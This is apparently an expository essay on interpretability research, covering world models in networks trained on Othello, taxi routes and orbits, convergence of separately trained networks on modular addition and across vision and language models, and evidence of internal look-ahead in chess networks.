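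In Jerpelea (2026), *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, the hidden process influenced text that was closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short passages while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same 95 per cent of the time and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-weight transformer on the text alone.

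A probe on the new network identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the ring and had access to the original model. The probe's R² for the full belief state was only 0.49, and much of this came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words. A network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41 on the same passages, although it could not have learned the ring. Each token gives only faint evidence of the hidden variable, and most of what the network has to learn is ordinary language, so it is not surprising that it tracks the variable imperfectly.

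### Othello

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible openings still made an illegal prediction only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the accuracy didn't come from memorisation.

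The current position determines which moves will be legal for the rest of the game, so a perfect predictor should keep track of it. Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than they did on an untrained network. More powerful probes, themselves small networks, misclassified only 1.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

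Li and colleagues had been looking for the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and their linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. These categories are convenient for predicting moves because black and white follow the same rules, but Li and colleagues had not derived them from the task.

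Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. They averaged even fewer, 0.06, on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector to the activations.

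The network therefore contains information about the board and uses it, but it can't work out the position as a human player would, by updating the board after every move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers, too few to make that many updates in a row. As with belief states, a transformer has to use a more parallel method.

OthelloGPT seems to rely heavily on local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that follows one of them. If somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

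To find more rules, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer. They then switched off the neurons linked to a particular line of discs that made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell by more than 90 per cent in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent of cases when a different line made the same move legal. The rules clearly matter, but the neurons that the questions did not predict well and the incomplete effect of switching neurons off suggest that the network also uses other methods.

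Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board. By then a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough to predict one. Changing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and simpler clues.

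*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats results like these as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns. This is reasonable as a claim about what information the network contains. But anyone who predicted that its algorithm would include one compact procedure for flipping discs, applied the same way all over the board, would have been wrong.

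### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A program can predict legal moves well without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores all previous moves and always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

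They tested whether something similar could happen in a real city. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of compass directions, each beginning with the start and destination, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. A network trained on shortest routes seemed to have learned the street map, which had 4,580 intersections. Almost all its predicted turns were legal, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activations 91 per cent of the time.

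Vafa and colleagues then tested whole continuations instead of single turns. The network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, but it did so only 10 per cent of the time. When two routes lead to different situations, some continuations should be legal after only one of them. The network recognised only 20 per cent of those continuations.

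They also drew a map from the routes produced by another network, which had been trained on random walks. They added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The map still had streets that would need flyovers, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random slips by a system with a good map.

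This mattered once there were detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes completed 69 per cent of journeys. When they replaced 10 per cent of the turns, it completed 8 per cent of journeys, although the destination could always be reached.

The tests were demanding, and one was arguably unfair, because even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would fail to recognise many legal continuations. It would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. The scores also depend on the probability a turn needs to count as allowed, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1 per cent. Lowering this threshold to one in a million raised the random-walk network's score for treating identical situations alike from about 0.5 to 0.99, but cut its score for recognising differences from 1.00 to 0.11. At one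 in 10,000, it did fairly well on both, scoring 0.79 and 0.97, while the network trained on shortest routes still scored only 0.36 and 0.29.

Later researchers tested different networks on the same benchmark. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network with 48 layers did much better than one with 12, while making the layers wider hardly helped. Keeping track of a position takes many steps, so a shallow network may be unable to do it well, whatever its training objective. The paper also uses test journeys that require planning no further ahead than those in training, because poor planning can look like a bad map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi routes to test networks that learn to predict several tokens at once. Shai and colleagues point out that, in theory,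 a perfect predictor needs the same belief states whether it predicts one token or several. Training on several tokens can therefore help only imperfect predictors.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, without knowing about gravity. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by this force, which also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits learns something closer to Kepler's geometry or Newton's force.

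Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, but it did so poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found no sign of Newton's law in these outputs. It produced a different and fairly absurd formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law from its outputs every time.

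The comparison may be too harsh. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the network saw only positions, which reveal little about mass. A heavier planet feels a proportionally stronger pull, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The original task therefore gave the network little reason to represent everything the new one required. Kepler, for example, could predict planets' positions without knowing the law of gravity. But the lack of information about mass can't explain why the formulas were so strange, or why they differed from sample to sample.

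Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in Othello. They gave boards random labels, trained networks on a few examples, and checked how the networks labelled the rest. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this, where 1 is perfect, and 0.62 on separating different positions. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks already trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. When they trained one type of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves.

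This is compatible with the accurate probes of Nanda and colleagues, because the labelling test measures whether a network readily uses the information for something new. The networks may also have differed in quality. Vafa and colleagues report that roughly 90 per cent of top predictions were legal, compared with 99.99 per cent for Othello-GPT.

### Why the results differ

The argument for belief states applies to perfect predictors, but a predictor can be nearly perfect while ignoring many distinctions. Suppose it gives 50–50 odds when a better one would be certain of the right answer, which adds one bit to its loss on that prediction. If the situation comes up once in 10,000 predictions, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits, so training puts little pressure on the predictor to correct the mistake. In Mess3, every letter changes the odds of the next one, and the same few hidden states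 matter all the time. Manhattan has millions of combinations of intersection and destination, most of which rarely occur.

The training data determine which distinctions are worth learning. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the Othello networks, including one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games:

| Training data | Probe accuracy | Same situation, same continuations | Differences recognised | Success with 10% detours |
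|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello games | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

The table uses nonlinear probes for Othello. A detour in Othello replaces the network's move with another legal one. Probe accuracy is above 90 per cent in every row, but the success rate with detours ranges from 3 to 100 per cent. A researcher with only the probe results would have thought that all five networks had good maps.

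Networks trained on random moves did far better than those trained on sensible ones. An expert player or an efficient driver uses only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict their moves without learning the rest. The random data sets were also much larger, but variety seems to matter more than quantity, at least in Manhattan. The routes with simulated traffic provided ten times as many examples as the plain shortest routes, for a network with about 17 times as many weights, and the scores hardly changed.

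The length of the tests also matters. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk network treated the same situation alike 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for longer continuations. Richens and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit, since it implies nothing about agents that only have to succeed at their next action. Even the longest continuation only tests the kind of sequence the network learned to predict. A network could pass all such tests in Othello and still be slow to learn which player has more discs, because the number of discs never determines whether a move is legal.

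## Adding on a clock face: whether separately trained networks agree

If a task determined a network's algorithm, two networks trained separately on it would learn the same algorithm. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so on a 12-hour clock 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives two numbers, scores every possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score. The task is small enough that researchers can analyze the trained networks almost completely.

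### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers. It saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, memorised them, and much later learned to answer the rest. They then worked out its algorithm from its weights and activations. The steps are easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is an angle of 30 degrees:

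1. Turn each number into an angle, and store the angle's cosine and sine. The number 8 becomes 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 becomes 180 degrees, or (−1, 0).
2. Combine the angles with two trigonometric identities, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives (0.5, 0.87), which is an angle of 60 degrees.
3. Score each answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60 degrees. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

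With 113 numbers, neighbouring angles are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 on a single circle. The network solves this by using five circles at once. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, which are the circles' *frequencies*. On the first circle, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998. On the other four, the same answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If the circles count equally, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

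These five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one frequency made the network much worse, while keeping only those five cut its loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

This is strong evidence for a claim about the algorithm, but the researchers found the algorithm by looking inside the network, not by deriving it from the task. An ordinary program would just add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

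### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add on a clock with 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, like the network above. The other had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Both kinds often arranged the numbers in circles. But the second step of the algorithm multiplies values from one number by values from the other. Ordinary attention can do this, while constant attention can only add the two numbers' vectors and pass on the result.

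The networks with constant attention used the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 is toward 7 o'clock, and so is the midpoint between 5 and 9. The midpoints between 12 and 2 and between 11 and 3 are toward 1 o'clock. All four pairs add up to 2, and all four midpoints lie on the line from 1 to 7. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the *Pizza*, because it cuts the clock face into slices, and the earlier one the *Clock*.

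The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The formulas for the scores show the same thing, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, *a* and *b* are the inputs and *c* is a possible answer:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Pizza's extra factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.26 for 8 and 3, and zero for 8 and 2. Using several circles helps because numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network got 33 per cent of answers right when the researchers let it use only one circle and 91 per cent when they let it use three.

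Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. Their first test measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the right answer's score was due to something other than the distance between the inputs. A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85. The second test compared the effects of small changes to each input's vector. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the vectors, so changing either one should have the same effect. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the Pizza network and 33 per cent similar in the Clock network.

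They also fitted both formulas to single circles from the Pizza network. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have taken the 75 per cent figure as reasonable support for it.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched, and some networks seemed to use both algorithms. Many fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in nearly perfect circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

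Anyone who wanted to predict the algorithm would therefore have needed to know how the network can combine its inputs.

### Two explanations of the same network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked how much networks vary when only their random starting weights differ. They studied *groups*, which are sets of operations where doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. In the card task, the network has to predict the combined effect of two shuffles.

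Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a *matrix*, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. There are several ways to do this, the simplest of which records only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks multiply such matrices, and that the trigonometry of the Clock is a special case of this. This description fitted networks of two designs trained on seven groups.

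However, the networks did not all use the same matrices. Among 50 that learned the five-card shuffles from different starting weights, most used two kinds of matrix and some used more, and the kinds varied from network to network. The networks often learned larger matrices, although the researchers had expected them to tend to learn the simplest kinds that would work. The researchers therefore rejected *strong universality*, the claim that all similarly trained networks develop the same parts. They accepted *weak universality*, the claim that networks share general principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways.

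Stander, Yu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five and six cards in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into classes, such as all the shuffles that put a certain card in a certain place. In their example, a neuron assigns each of the two shuffles a value of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the two values sum to zero if and only if the combined shuffle belongs to the class. Knowing whether a five-card shuffle belongs to each of 25 such classes is enough to identify it.

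Both teams tested their accounts by intervening on the networks. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced neurons with the matrix entries they predicted, the loss fell by 70 per cent. A successful intervention can evidently support more than one description of the same network. Two papers may also report different algorithms for similar networks.

### One scheme behind the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one scheme, which also resembles the sorting of shuffles into classes. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one hard question about a number into several easier ones. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3,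 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

A clock with 113 numbers can't be split up like this, because 113 is prime, but each circle can still narrow down the answer approximately. The circle with a frequency of 14 gives high scores to the right answer and to the numbers 8 or 16 above or below it, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. The other circles eliminate most of the numbers in this set.

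Their scheme, unlike the task alone, predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the size of the clock. They proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of that size. For 113 numbers, their formula implies that six frequencies give a 90 per cent chance that the right answer will outscore every other by at least a tenth of its own score. For 1,130 numbers, it takes eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically, in Clock and Pizza transformers as well as in simpler networks. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes, which learned about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or letting the network learn its own codes changes this.

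Waves and circles also appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that multiply also use only a few frequencies, which become visible when the numbers are arranged by exponent. It explains that researchers had previously found all the frequencies at once because they listed the numbers in a different order. Arranging the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition on another circle. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 2 is the second power of 3, and 6 is the third. Adding the exponents gives the fifth power, which is 5, and 2 × 6 is also 5 on this clock.

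Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, denying that the Clock occurs naturally in these networks. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and looked at all the neurons for one frequency together. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the flat disc expected of a Pizza network. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were very similar, though not identical. But their own statistics show a large difference between the two groups on the test that compares the effects of changing each input, although that test can't always classify a single network correctly.

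A fourth design, which keeps the two numbers separate at first, produced a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count this as the same algorithm, since the disc is a flattened doughnut and all the networks turn one of these shapes into a circle. But once numbers are on circles, turning a doughnut into a circle is modular addition, so saying that all the networks do this comes close to saying that they all add.

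### How alike is the same?

The answer to whether these networks agree depends on what they have to share:

| What the networks must share | Do they share it? |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons that each narrow down the answer with waves | Yes, across the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The way they combine the two numbers | Not according to Zhong and colleagues, but very nearly according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
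| The particular matrices or frequencies | No, they vary with the random starting weights |
| The number of neurons that do the work | No, it varies with the method of training |

The last row comes from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's usual set-up, a network adding on a clock with 31 numbers effectively used 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer. Adjusting training so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal raised this to 254. Every training method that led to grokking produced the same trigonometric algorithm, but the networks that spread the work over more neurons coped better when the researchers deleted some at random, while the others later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

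Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Quicksort and bubblesort are also the same algorithm if "comparing items and moving them" is detailed enough. There is no single right level of detail, but a description should at least predict something beyond correct answers. The shared scheme does this by predicting how many frequencies a network needs, and the distinction between Clock and Pizza does it by predicting which pairs of numbers a network will do worse on. Predicting how a network will respond to damage or further training requires the most detailed description.

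### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

We may not learn much about large models from modular addition, because it may be too easy. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins (2024) proposed the *contravariance principle*, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and the more alike successful systems should be. In the same year, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) compares this convergence to the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful models resemble each other, like Tolstoy's happy families.

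We can set out the argument for convergence in five steps:

1. Every task that a network must do well rules out some internal representations.
2. A network that must do many hard tasks therefore has fewer to choose from.
3. Larger networks are more likely to find one of the best of those that remain.
4. Training favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.
5. Images and text are both products of the same world, so the best simple representation of either is a model of that world.

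The first step is safe, since adding a requirement can't create new solutions. The second needs a further reason, because the solutions that remain need not be more alike. There are infinitely many whole numbers above 10, and excluding everything below a million leaves infinitely many that are just as far apart. Any network's representation can also be recoded in countless ways that work equally well, as in Anderson's argument about mental images.

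Simplicity is supposed to provide this reason, but the training method partly determines what counts as simple. Sager and colleagues got either a compact network or a spread-out one, depending on how they trained it. The subtitle of *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explicitly limits its claim of strong alignment to "minimal solutions to hard tasks", and Nayebi's proof that two agents' memories converge also assumed minimal memories. As for the third step, the networks trained on taxi routes were far from the best possible solution, even though most of their turns were legal.

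The fifth step doesn't account for the fact that images and text carry different information about the same world. A photograph contains the exact position of every object in it, while a caption usually names only a few of those objects.

### Do vision and language models agree?

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis by comparing models trained only on images with models trained only on text. For their main measure, they used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The score is 1 if all ten always match, and would be about 0.01 for two unrelated models, since ten is about 1 per cent of 1,024.

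More capable language models matched vision models better, but the scores reached only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making models deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even when the models are no more alike. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky result. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 chances. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded, and calculated the scores that would arise by chance.

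After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. Agreement about which items are near neighbours remained significant, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. Later researchers have adopted the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies it to 204 pairs of models, with 500 shuffles.

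Two studies from late 2026 seem to conflict. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable models, including newer ones, still agree better, provided the captions are clean and informative. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear translation can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist however large models become. They also find that models combining vision and language fail less often when their two halves are better aligned.

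These results are compatible, because scores can rise with capability and still level off far below 1. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also reports that a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind. Good captions are important, which suggests that agreement depends partly on how much information the pictures and text share.

Shared neighbours are also a fairly coarse kind of agreement. Two models can both place a picture of a dog near other pictures of dogs without agreeing on much else. *Escaping Plato's Cave* argues that the real difficulty lies in small differences, such as whether a brown dog is chasing a red ball or a blue one. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), however, reports that vision and language models pick up subtle distinctions in meaning that match human judgements.

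Even a perfect score would not show that two models use the same algorithm. A Clock network and a Pizza network use different algorithms, but if they have the same frequency, they put the numbers in the same places on a circle, so every number has the same neighbours in both. Two Clock networks with different frequencies would get a low score even though they use the same algorithm. On a clock with 113 numbers, the nearest neighbours of 50 are 49 and 51 with a frequency of 1, but 42 and 58 with a frequency of 14.

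### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, offer evidence that networks with identical outputs can have different internal structures. Each of their tiny networks takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had evolved some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. The researchers then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures, including one of a skull.

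The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits up information that belongs together, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that observing only the output can't distinguish two such representations, but intervening can.

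This refutes the idea that the same output implies the same structure, but it is weaker evidence against convergence in large models. Drawing one picture is a narrow task, and under the contravariance principle narrow tasks can have many solutions. The two groups of networks were also produced in very different ways, since Picbreeder's visitors were exploring and had no target picture in mind. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too. One could test this by changing one ability in a large model, such as arithmetic, and checking whether that disturbs abilities that should be unrelated.

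### When the method disagrees with itself

To compare large models in more detail, researchers need to break the models' activations into meaningful parts. They often do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a long list of features and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a mention of a city.

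In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. The pattern held for three language models and several types of autoencoder, though an older type was more consistent than the current best.

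The language model was the same each time, so the variation comes from the method and isn't evidence that language models differ inside. There may be many good ways to break down the same activations. For example, a list of features could rebuild the vector (1, 1) from a single feature, or from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

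The result is indirect evidence about the model. If the model had one obvious set of features, a good method should find most of them every time. Perhaps there is no such set, or perhaps there are far more than 131,000 features and each autoencoder finds a different selection. Either way, anyone who uses autoencoders to compare two models should first run the method twice on one of them. If two lists from a single model share only 30 per cent of their features, a 30 per cent overlap between two models is no evidence that they differ.

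## Strong play in chess and Sokoban: whether planning must happen inside

Many people have expected anything that plays chess well to think ahead. From Alan Turing's first explorations to Deep Blue, programmers built chess programs around *search*, in which a program generates possible lines of play, compares where they lead and chooses the move that starts the best one.

Looking ahead requires less than search does. A chess player looks ahead if she sees that a pawn will capture her knight and that her rook can then give checkmate, but she has considered only one line of play. A player might also neither look ahead nor search, and just recognise the kind of position in which a knight sacrifice tends to work.

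### The agent structure problem

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that an agent-like architecture could be defined as one that has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a counterexample, because filling it in might take something agent-like. He widened the claim to say that the agent-like architecture might be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, since somebody still has to pick out a good one.

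This makes the claim more plausible, but we can then infer less from it about what is inside any particular system. A wasp might follow a fixed routine without planning, and the claim would still hold if evolution counts as the search that produced the routine.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asked for a proof that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. He defined a search process as a largely separate part that takes in any of a broad range of problems and returns a plan. It need not list actions one by one. Theorems that show only equivalent behaviour, such as the Good Regulator Theorem, would not count, because he wanted a conclusion about internal structure.

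One commenter objected that an agent could do without separate parts. It could start with a rough plan, sample many possible models of the world, and adjust the plan slightly for each one, and more for models that fit the evidence better. The agent should eventually reach the same plan as one that first works out what the world is like, without ever storing a best model. The commenter conceded that this method would generally need more computation. As with the lookup table, a theorem might therefore have to include a limit on resources.

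Alex Altair and colleagues sketched such a theorem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. They want a function ε(*t*, δ, *n*) of how long a system has run (*t*), how far its performance falls short of the ideal (δ), and its length (*n*). The theorem would guarantee that the system's degree of agent structure is at least 1 − ε, on a scale where a lookup table scores about 0 and an ideal agent scores 1. The guarantee is empty if ε is 1, so they hope to show that ε shrinks towards 0 as systems run for longer and perform better. But they have not defined the degree of agent structure, and they say they do not yet have even a conjecture.

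A refutation would also be useful. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, points out that it would mean systems can perform reliably in many environments without having the internal structure of an agent. The group thinks such systems would be less dangerous.

### Grandmaster chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess with no search program around it. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. During play, the transformer scores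 each legal move in a separate pass, and a simple program picks the move with the highest score.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. In a tournament between programs, the versions with search did better:

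| Player | Search while playing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

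Search adds 566 points to Leela's Elo rating. By the Elo formula, the network without search would score about 4 per cent in a match against the full program.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It might give the same top score to moves that force checkmate in three and in five, then switch between the two plans from turn to turn, because it has no record of its earlier moves. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them. The network therefore had some outside help with planning, though only when it was already far ahead.

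These results refute the claim that grandmaster-level play against people requires running a search program during play, but the network itself may still look ahead. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or 16 layers solved many more puzzles than equally large networks with 2 or 4. We would expect this if the layers carried out successive steps of a search, but many other computations also benefit from more layers.

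### Looking ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens inside a version of Leela's network with 109 million weights. This network chooses a move in one pass, and its activations are divided among the 64 squares of the board. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

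The third move, counting both players' moves, is the player's next move after the opponent replies. A probe identified that move's destination square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

They then tested whether the network used this information. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the right answer no longer worked. They copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into a run on the original. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the third move lands had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, typically had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only 37 per cent.

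One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting a single one in that head to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

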